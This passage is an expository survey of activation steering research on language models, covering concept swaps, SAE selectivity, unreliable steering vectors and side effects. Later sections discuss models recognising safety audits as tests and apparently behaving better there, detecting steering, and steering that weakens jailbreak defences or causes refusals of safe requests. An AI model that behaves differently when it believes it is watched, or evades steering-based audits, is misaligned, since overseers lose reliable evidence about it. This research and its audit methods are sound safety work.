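Multiplying the activation by $V^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each direction it contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of France and 1 of China ends up with 1 of France and 5 of China. The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same, and the method needs no second input.

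With this swap in place, Claude gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. The result fits a causal model in which these facts follow from the country. It also means the swap can't change the country without also changing the language.

Swaps succeeded less often across a wider range of concepts. The researchers tried 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, and counted a success when the expected answer became the model's most likely one. This happened in 76 cases (40%), or 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept's direction was only weakly present before the swap, which a user could check in advance.

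In another experiment, the model had to infer the concept before using it. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8. Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers tested whether the swap might work only because the spider direction contains some of the direction for "8". They swapped either the animals or the answers, starting at different layers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that Claude used the animal to work out the number. They also split ordinary concept vectors, which they computed by averaging activations, into a part made of a few word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. When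 Claude had to name something it was thinking of, swapping this part put the new word among its top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size. The word directions have an advantage in this test because the researchers constructed them based on what the model is likely to say.

While Claude read a Spanish text, researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked what language the text was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the text, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell whether a French sentence interrupted the passage. The pattern held across eight passages. The swap controls what the model reports and infers about the language, but a user who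 wanted French prose would need a different intervention.

These swaps succeed less often than DISCOVER, but the comparison favours DISCOVER. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to each task separately, while the Claude experiments use the same directions for every prompt. The Claude experiments mainly measure whether the expected answer appeared, so the 192 swaps provide little evidence of how many unrelated answers changed.

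### Steering one concept and measuring the others

A researcher who wants to steer sentiment or tense usually has no causal model that predicts every answer, but can still label several concepts in advance, steer one and measure them all. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences they generated from a grammar and labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of SAE on activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for 382,459 of these sentences.

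The concepts looked well separated by the usual measures of detection. Most features were informative about only one concept, although fully capturing a concept generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering might be too weak to change the target concept but would not affect the others.

For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. A classifier on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in concept $j$ when they steer the feature for concept $i$, selectivity is

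$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

The sum leaves out other values of the same concept, because making a text more positive necessarily makes it less negative. A selectivity of 1 means the target moved as far as all the unrelated concepts combined. The table shows averages for three types of SAE. "Weak" and "strong" mean that two of the concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9, respectively, in the training data.

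| SAE type | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Every average selectivity is below 1, so on average the unrelated concepts together moved further than the target. But that total covers seven to nine values, so at a selectivity of 0.3 the target still moved two to three times as far as a typical unrelated value. Some individual concepts did much better than average, with a selectivity of up to 1.29 for a sparse shift autoencoder on Pythia.

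In four of the six comparisons, selectivity was higher when the two concepts were strongly correlated in the training data, so these correlations don't explain the poor selectivity.

The results for sparse shift autoencoders matter most for causal grounding, because Joshi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, each direction this method learns matches one true concept. In all four columns, the method was less selective than the Top-K SAE, which has no such guarantee, though the difference was tiny for strongly correlated concepts on Pythia. The theorem covers only the activations at one layer, so steering even a correctly identified concept can have side effects in the output. For example, later layers can respond to a direction for sentiment by changing the domain.

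The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary steering. Five times the highest observed value is a strong push, both models are small, and the effects were measured with a classifier on the final layer rather than in text the model wrote. Mueller and colleagues also chose features by how well they detect a concept, which is often a poor guide to how well they steer. But the central finding doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Steering affected many other concepts, and this couldn't have been predicted from the detection scores.

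### Causal minimality for text

The first version of the paper by Kong and colleagues extends their theory to language models in an appendix. The main text and all the edits described in the previous section deal with images. For images, causal minimality means few connections between concepts, whereas for text it means few possible states per concept. Suppose a model needs to represent only whether a noun is singular or plural. A learned concept with fourteen states, one for each combination of grammatical number and day of the week, might fit the text equally well, but causal minimality favors the concept with two states.

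The successful image edits therefore aren't evidence for the text theory, which needs its own experiments. The link between the theory and SAEs is also indirect here, because a feature can take any positive value and so has no fixed number of states. The results of Mueller and colleagues suggest testing the theory by steering one textual concept, measuring several others, and checking whether the units that satisfy the theory's conditions are more selective than ordinary features.

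### Steering several attributes at once

The simplest way to steer two attributes is to add both vectors:

$$h' = h + a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length one and an overlap of 0.3, adding both at strength 10 moves the activation along $v_1$ by 13 instead of 10, so the first concept comes out stronger than intended. With an overlap of −0.3, the activation moves by only 7.

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the effects on the output add up. They steered two features separately, summed the changes in a concept's log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. They used strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's highest observed value. The sum predicted the combined change almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 to 1.00 for every type of SAE, even when the concepts were strongly correlated in the training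 data.

Steering effects can add up even when they are unselective, meaning that steering one attribute also changes another. Suppose steering towards positive sentiment raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3 and of science by 1, while steering towards science raises the log-odds of science by 4 and lowers those of positive sentiment by 1. Using both raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 5. A user who considered only the targets would expect increases of 3 and 4, but anyone who has measured the side effects can predict the actual result.

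A user might even be able to cancel a side effect. If effects also grow in proportion to strength, which additivity alone doesn't guarantee, the user can solve

$$3a - b = 3, \qquad a + 4b = 0$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths for sentiment and science. The solution is $a \approx 0.92$ and $b \approx -0.23$, which raises positive sentiment by 3 and leaves science unchanged. This requires measuring every concept that the user wants to protect, so it does nothing for side effects that nobody thought to measure.

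Additivity should also fail when the combined steering vectors become large. Rescaling limits the activation's total length, so adding one vector shrinks the others, even if they are all perpendicular. If one added vector is as long as the original activation and perpendicular to it, its length after rescaling is 0.71 times that of the whole activation. With two such vectors, also perpendicular to each other, the figure for each is 0.58. With ten, it is 0.30 for each vector and for the original activation. The effect was evidently small in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, but they steered only two features at a time. DISCOVER's edits to relative clauses changed many word-role pairs at once and still succeeded 95.8% of the time. Those edits replace part of an activation instead of adding vectors to it, so they need not make it much longer.

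## Why the same lever works on some inputs and not others

Most of the effects described so far are averages over many inputs. A vector's reliability depends on how much its effect varies from one input to the next at a fixed layer and strength.

Researchers often measure it on questions with two possible answers, one that matches the target behaviour ($y^+$) and one that doesn't ($y^-$). The model's leaning on question $x$ is the difference between the two logits, and the effect of steering is the change in that difference:

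$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-), \qquad \Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m(x)$$

The table shows invented effects of two vectors on the same five questions. An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7.

| Question | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
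| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The averages are equal, but vector B pushes the model the wrong way on two of the five questions, which are called anti-steerable inputs. The model's answers to these may stay the same, since a leaning that falls from 5 to 3 still favours the matching answer.

How can a fixed push have opposite effects? For small strengths $a$, the effect is approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx a\; g(x) \cdot v$$

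where $g(x)$ lists how much the leaning changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. The vector $v$ is the same for every input, but $g(x)$ depends on the input. With $v = (1, 1)$, an input with $g = (2, -1)$ moves by 1 per unit of strength, and one with $g = (1, -2)$ moves by −1. A steering vector is therefore reliable only if the later layers respond to it in much the same way on every input.

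### Unsteerable behaviours

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test traits and attitudes. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector as the difference in mean activations at the answer token and applied it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They defined steerability as the slope of the model's average leaning between the two answers against steering strength.

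Steering's effects varied widely between behaviours and between inputs for the same behaviour. On a dataset about accepting changes to the model's own goals, the effect was strong and similar for most inputs. On one about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the effects fell into two groups. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, and for many behaviours the typical effect was near zero.

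Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. A vector could work much better when the matching answer was B than when it was A, or better for "Yes" than for "No", and the favoured answer differed between datasets. Suppose that steering raises the model's leaning towards the behaviour by 1 and its leaning towards the letter B by 2. Questions whose matching answer is B then move by 3 and the others by −1. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 1, half the inputs are anti-steerable, and the effects form two groups. The vector in this example acts consistently on every question, and the apparent unreliability comes from its side effect of favouring B.

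Tan and colleagues found this bias even though they had split the training examples equally between the letters. An equal split cancels the letter's contribution to the average only if that contribution is equal and opposite in the two kinds of example. The answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

They offer three possible reasons why some behaviours can't be steered. The datasets may be too small or too low in quality, the model may not represent the behaviour along a straight direction, or the label may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. For example, a dataset called "power-seeking" could mix questions about money with questions about political office, and the average vector might not work well for either. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

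### Transfer to changed prompts

A vector also has to work with prompts that differ from those used to compute it. To test this, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or before the user's question. In some tests, the system message encouraged the behaviour while the user's message discouraged it.

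Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy with the changed ones. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But a rank correlation measures only whether the behaviours keep their order, and the effects themselves were weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen. To measure the loss, Tan and colleagues compared a vector from prompts of type $A$ with one computed directly from prompts of type $B$, using both on type $B$:

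$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A,\, B)}{s(v_B,\, B)}$$

Here $s$ is the steerability. A ratio of 0.6 means that the transferred vector has 60% of the effect of a vector made for the new prompts. The ratio tended to be lower the more the unsteered model's behaviour differed between the two kinds of prompt, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The relationship is weak but inconvenient, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

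Transfer to new kinds of input is also a stricter test of the linear representation hypothesis than success on the original prompts. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a steering vector can work on inputs similar to those it was derived from even if the concept has no single direction across the whole activation space.

The two models agreed fairly well on which behaviours were steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.769 for the original prompts and 0.586 for the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset and not of the model. Squaring the correlations gives a rough measure of how much of the ranking the models share. It is about 59% for the original prompts, which fits "mostly", but about 34% for the changed ones, where the word seems a little strong.

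### Braun's 36 behaviours

Braun tried to explain why behaviours differ so much. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 of these two-choice datasets, each with 1,000 questions, at layer 13 of 32 with a strength of 1. For each behaviour, he computed a vector from 250 questions and measured its effect on 500 others.

He also tested whether better training prompts would make the vectors more reliable. The prompts could include any combination of the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. At least one of these was needed to make the positive and negative prompts differ, so there were seven types of prompt. The table gives the ranges across these seven types.

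| Behaviours | Average effect | Inputs pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

For the most steerable behaviours, steering multiplied the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23, but it made that answer less likely on at least one question in eleven. The share of anti-steerable questions, where steering has the opposite of its intended effect, ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

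No prompt type was clearly the best. Different prompt types produced very different steering vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others, and for many pairs of prompt types the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. Braun concludes that the model's representation of a behaviour determines reliability, and that the wording of the training prompts matters little.

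His results for individual questions complicate this conclusion. The correlations between prompt types were much more mixed across questions, and some involving the prompts with five worked examples were negative. Two vectors for one behaviour can therefore be equally good on average and fail on different questions. Average steerability may depend on how the model represents the behaviour, but success on a particular question also depends on which of several similar vectors the researcher uses.

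### Two predictors of steerability

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. Both can be computed before steering.

The first is directional agreement. Each training question $i$ gives a difference $\Delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Agreement is their average cosine with the vector:

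$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 if every question gives the same direction, and is close to 0 if the directions are scattered.

The second is the separation of the positive and negative examples along the steering line, which runs through their two averages. Braun projects every activation onto this line and computes

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

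where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the projected positive and negative examples, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d' = 4$ and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, then $d' = 1$ and they overlap heavily.

Across the 36 datasets, each predictor had a statistically significant rank correlation with the steerability ranking, the average effect and the share of anti-steerable questions. The two predictors also correlated with each other. More steerable behaviours needed fewer examples to produce a stable vector, though for most datasets a vector built from 100 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500.

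Braun's measurements of length give an idea of how much the training examples disagree. He divided the length of each difference by the length of the steering vector. The results centred near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and averaged more than 4 for the least steerable ones. If all differences had the same length $L$, then

$$\|v\|^2 = v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i = L\,\|v\| \cdot \text{agreement}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\|v\|}{L}$$

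A ratio of 2 therefore means an agreement of about 0.5, and a ratio above 4 means an agreement below 0.25. By this estimate, a typical training example points about 60 degrees away from the vector even for the most steerable behaviours.

The length of the average is a confounding factor in these numbers. When examples disagree, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter. A strength of 1 then gives a smaller push for behaviours with low agreement, which would reduce their average effect even if the direction were right. But a shorter push in the same direction shouldn't reverse the effect, so the correlation with the share of anti-steerable questions is better evidence that the direction itself matters.

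### Is the problem that behaviours are not straight lines?

Braun argues that steering is unreliable because a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, and some behaviours are too complicated for a single direction to approximate. This is plausible and consistent with the curved regions that other researchers have found in activation space, but low agreement can also occur when a behaviour is perfectly linear.

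Suppose the behaviour always changes an activation by $(1, 0)$, and the difference between the answer letters adds $(0, 2)$ on half of the questions and $(0, -2)$ on the other half. The training differences are then $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, which is the behaviour's direction, yet agreement is only 0.45. Low agreement may mean that the behaviour is a small part of what differs between the two answers, in which case averaging over enough examples would remove the rest.

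The experiment with prompt types supports this alternative. Prompts with an instruction or worked examples produced much higher agreement, especially when they left out the answer. With an instruction and no answer, the vector from ten examples had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. But the vectors from these prompts didn't steer better. Their agreement is probably high because all positive prompts for a behaviour start with the same text, and all negative prompts start with another, so every pair contains the same difference. For a fixed prompt type, agreement predicts which behaviours are steerable, but changing the prompts to raise agreement doesn't make steering more reliable.

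Braun also projected the activations onto directions learned by two standard linear classifiers. Even for behaviours that were hard to steer, these directions separated the positive from the negative examples with little or no overlap. This is little evidence either way on whether those behaviours have a straight direction that difference in means misses, because he tested each classifier on the same 1,000 activations he had trained it on, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can generally separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

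*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same project, mentions a second possibility, that the model may have a consistent direction but the training examples fail to bring it out. Telling the two possibilities apart would require an intervention. Braun acknowledges that his evidence is correlational and that a common cause could produce both the geometry and the successful steering. A useful experiment would compare a straight push with a curved path on the behaviours with low agreement. If curvature is the problem, the curved path should help these behaviours most.

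The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, one way of computing vectors, and questions with two answers. This is enough to show that steering can fail often despite a good average result, and that both predictors work in a setting where other researchers had already found large differences between behaviours. The study can't provide a threshold above which a vector is safe to use on another model. It also doesn't measure how often steering backfires in ordinary writing, where there are no answer letters A and B to interfere.

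### Newer models

At least one of the two predictors also works for newer models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested several measures of how well positive and negative examples separate in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models, and found they correlate with steerability across datasets and layers. One of the best, mean alignment, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 in analyses that controlled for differences between datasets or layers. A simple signal-to-noise ratio did about as well. More complex geometric measures rarely did better. One, the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy, correlated with steerability for truthfulness but not consistently elsewhere.

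These results conflict with those of Bas and Novak, who found almost no relation between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They had a judge rate freely written answers, so the vector had to sustain a behaviour over a whole text, which is harder than shifting the balance between two tokens. They also measured separation by distance alone, which is a poor guide when each group is widely spread. It is unclear which difference matters more, but a predictor that works on two-choice questions needs to be tested on free text before it is used there.

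*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports an even stronger relationship. It gives each concept a score, $A_{\text{lin}}$, and compares it with how much steering changes the probability of a target word. In the main analysis, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of such a correlation can be trivial, because concepts with a score near zero can hardly be steered at all. Without those concepts, the correlation stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 for Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, but it was weaker for smaller models, where few concepts remained. The score could help a user decide which concepts to try steering, but it doesn't predict on which inputs a generally good vector will fail.

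### Steerability and model size

According to UC San Diego, the 2026 *Science* study found newer and larger models more steerable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* partly supports this with results from Pythia, a family of models of many sizes. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 out of 23 in the 160-million-parameter model to 9 out of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, levelling off after 2.8 billion parameters.

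The average change in the target word's probability rose about 3.4-fold over the same range. Across the five sizes, from smallest to largest, it was 1.1, 3.8, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.7 percentage points. Among the four larger models, it did not clearly increase with size. Even in the largest model, most of the concepts were not steerable.

In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods (DoLa, function vectors and task vectors) on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a handful of models. The effects varied substantially from model to model, so difference in means is not the only unreliable method, and a method that works on a few models may not work on another.

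A larger model may be more steerable in the sense that it represents more concepts clearly, so more vectors have some effect. That effect can still vary widely between inputs, and the larger model could also be harder to steer than a smaller one when the vector contradicts something the model reliably gets right.

### Steering against well-known facts

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a post on GreaterWrong, argues that this resistance will grow. Steering must be strong enough to change the answer but weak enough to leave the model coherent. If capable models become better at correcting for steering, the minimum strength needed to change the answer will rise, and once it exceeds the maximum that leaves the model coherent, no strength will work.

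The post tests this by asking Gemma 3 models of different sizes "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the correct answer is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" at the end of a sentence about the caracara. At each steering strength, the author counted how many answers contained the word "owl" and measured how much performance fell on five simple programming questions. Smaller models were much easier to steer to the wrong answer. The larger ones became incoherent before they called the caracara an owl. Two further questions, one involving Sydney and Canberra and one involving Venus and Mercury, showed the same trend across the three smallest models.

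This is a small test of a simple method. Each vector came from a single pair of words, whereas Braun needed about 150 pairs to get a stable vector for most of his datasets. Five programming questions are a very coarse measure of lost ability. One commenter recommended steering at more layers, which could matter a great deal because the method in the *Science* paper adds vectors at every layer. The comments also include a report of steering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, using directions derived from the models' weights, with no clear limit found.

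The post's author is more worried by the trend with model size than by the failures themselves, and thinks specific false facts are probably unusually hard to steer a model towards. He suspects larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a push at one point leaves other routes to "falcon" intact. This explanation doesn't require the model to notice anything. A push towards politeness might still work as well on larger models as on small ones, since no stored fact contradicts it.

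### Recovery and awareness

A model can also recover partway through an answer, following the vector at first and then returning to the question while steering continues. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* notes that Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, already does this. This may happen because the model reads its own earlier words as input. If they include an irrelevant sentence about owls, a model that is good at spotting mistakes in a text may correct this one too. The effect of a vector can therefore depend on the length of the answer, and a test of only the next token would miss the recovery.

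Recovering from steering and reporting an inserted concept are both different from being aware of steering. In Anthropic's experiments with swapped concepts, the inserted concept affected what Claude reported thinking of, but this doesn't establish that Claude could tell the concept came from outside. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, models can weakly detect steering, and developers can strengthen this ability fairly easily by fine-tuning.

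### Steering in safety audits

Awareness matters most when developers use steering to test a model. An audit may place a model in an invented situation, such as one where deception would help it reach a goal, and record what it does. If the model recognises the situation as a test, good behaviour there is only weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* traces how quickly this became a practical problem. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus was tested on finding a sentence in a long document and remarked that the test seemed artificial. In September 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its test environments, which complicated the results. By February 2026, Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6's low rates of deception were partly because it recognised the tests.

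One response is to find a direction for "this is a test" and steer against it. The author expects simple vectors to become less effective at this, but says that more elaborate methods, such as switching off SAE features, seem to work on the newest Claude models. The caracara test may also be too pessimistic, because the model infers from uncertain clues whether a conversation is a test, and the author thinks such a belief may be easier to change than a well-known fact.

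Variation between inputs is a problem for an audit even if the vector works on average. Suppose that steering makes a model less likely to recognise the test in 65 of 100 scenarios and more likely in the other 35. Average recognition may fall, but the model could behave well in those 35 scenarios because it has recognised the test. The auditor has to measure recognition in each scenario and separately examine those where it fell. Unspoken recognition is harder to measure, since the vector might stop the model from mentioning the test even though the model still acts on having recognised it. A model that detects steering would also have another clue that it is being tested.

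An audit of this kind also needs random directions as a control. Suppose deception rises from 2% to 8% of scenarios when the auditor steers against test recognition, but random vectors of the same length raise it to 7%. Most of the increase then comes from disturbing the model, and only one percentage point is left to attribute to the chosen direction. A result like this is quite possible, given how far perpendicular vectors moved Qwen's logits in the experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath. Without the control, the auditor could mistake the whole increase for evidence that the model had been hiding its real behaviour. The auditor should try several random directions, since a single one might have an unusually large or small effect, and should apply them at the same length, layer and token positions as the chosen direction.

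## Side effects on other concepts, abilities and safeguards

A steering vector can have its intended effect on every input and still change other things. The simplest cause is overlap between concept directions. If the unit vectors for politeness ($v$) and formality ($u$) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding $5v$ to an activation raises its formality reading (its component along $u$) by 3.

A researcher who knows about the overlap can subtract the formality part from the politeness vector:

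$$v' = v - 0.6\,u$$

A push along $v'$ leaves the formality reading unchanged, but it must be 6.25 long instead of 5 to raise the politeness reading by 5. Longer pushes tend to disturb unprotected concepts.

Steering one concept can change another even if their directions don't overlap at the steered layer, because later layers combine directions that were separate before. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) estimates these changes with the same approximation that explained why one push can have opposite effects on different inputs. Under this approximation, a later feature moves in proportion to its sensitivity along the steering vector. Suppose politeness is $(1, 0)$ and formality is $(0, 1)$, so they don't overlap, but the next layer computes its own formality value as $0.5\,h_1 + h_2$. A push of 5 along politeness then raises that value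 by 2.5.

The approximation holds only for small pushes. If a later feature has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 4)$ and the activation starts at $(0, 1)$, a push of 2 along politeness leaves the feature at 0, while a push of 5 raises it to 2. A test with a small push can therefore miss a side effect that appears at the strength a user needs.

### Early measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of the model used in the Golden Gate demonstration, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Accuracy changed little at strengths between −5 and 5, whichever feature they steered, but fell sharply outside that range.

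Steering had side effects on the model's attitudes at strengths well within the range that looked safe on the exam. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. As in other experiments, it was hard to predict a feature's effects from the texts that activate it.

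Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias measured by BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotypes. The multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy on those questions.

These measurements are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question. The researchers also steered the model while it read each question, so some effects may come from a distorted reading. In a small comparison, prompts and steering had comparable side effects on the abortion and immigration questions.

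### Lower scores on harmless questions

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals when clamped to a high value, from those active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then compared the effects of clamping this feature at two values with those of a system message that told the model to consider safety first.

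| Measure | No intervention | Safety message | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

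The lower exam scores are harder to explain than the refusals of safe requests. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing an exam question. It gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other options. At a clamp value of 12, its MMLU score was only 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell in every category, including mathematics. Poor reconstruction by the SAE doesn't explain the loss, because O'Brien and colleagues added the reconstruction error back to the activation.

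The loss of ability seems to come from clamping a feature high on every input rather than from refusal itself. Steering a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, could lower scores even further than steering refusal did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering lowered scores similarly on Llama 3.1 8B, where MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%.

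Part of the problem is that outputs mostly began to change only at clamp values above 10, which left little room for a setting that worked without doing damage. O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small dictionary, and they suggest that a larger one might contain a more precise refusal feature. They also recommend steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe, so most exam questions would not be steered.

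### Three kinds of specificity

Many evaluations check only for broad damage of this sort. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three parts:

- **General specificity** means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- **Control specificity** means that behaviour closely related to the target stays the same. A model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
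- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

A review of twelve earlier methods and benchmarks found that eight included some test of general specificity and two included some test of control specificity, but none included a test of robust specificity.

Their main experiment reduces needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five ways of computing a vector on four chat models, with 256 training examples. These included harmful requests followed by refusals, so that the vector would leave proper refusals alone. One method, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for needless refusal and another for proper refusal. It makes the first perpendicular to the second, using the same subtraction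 as in the politeness example, and removes the result from the activations.

The jailbreak test combined each of 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts, for a total of 2,500 attacks. Each table cell lists the scores without steering, with difference in means and with partial orthogonalisation, in that order. The safety scores come from a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Answers harmless requests (%) | Safe on harmful requests (%) | Safe under jailbreaks (%) |
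|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 / 92 / 93 | 97 / 93 / 94 | 55 / 27 / 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 / 94 / 91 | 88 / 86 / 93 | 60 / 44 / 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 / 100 / 96 | 95 / 87 / 96 | 92 / 77 / 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 / 81 / 72 | 92 / 96 / 96 | 60 / 44 / 50 |

Steering reduced needless refusals on all four models and mostly preserved safety on plainly harmful requests. It also preserved general abilities, except that one method lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. Gemma scored 0% on GSM8K even without steering, so that test could not detect a loss in Gemma. Under jailbreaks, however, every method made every model less safe. The largest drop in safety was 30 points, for a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

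Partial orthogonalisation protected the models somewhat better than difference in means, but it recovered only 3 to 6 of the 15 to 28 points lost. On Gemma, it achieved only half the gain on harmless requests.

A steering vector that leaves ordinary refusals intact can still weaken the defence against jailbreaks, possibly because a jailbreak makes a harmful request's activations resemble those of a harmless one. Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations at layer 20 and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. A vector that increases compliance with requests in that region would therefore increase compliance with both. The plot covers one layer of one model and only the two directions of greatest variation, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction won't solve the problem,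 because jailbreak requests barely activate that direction.

Goyal and Daumé also report that larger gains on the target often came with larger losses of robustness. This holds for some comparisons between methods on the same model, but not between models, since the smaller Llama gained the most from steering and lost less robustness than the larger one.

The same pattern appeared in a second task, steering models to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. Steered models followed the document more often and still answered well without one, but irrelevant or misleading passages distracted them more easily.

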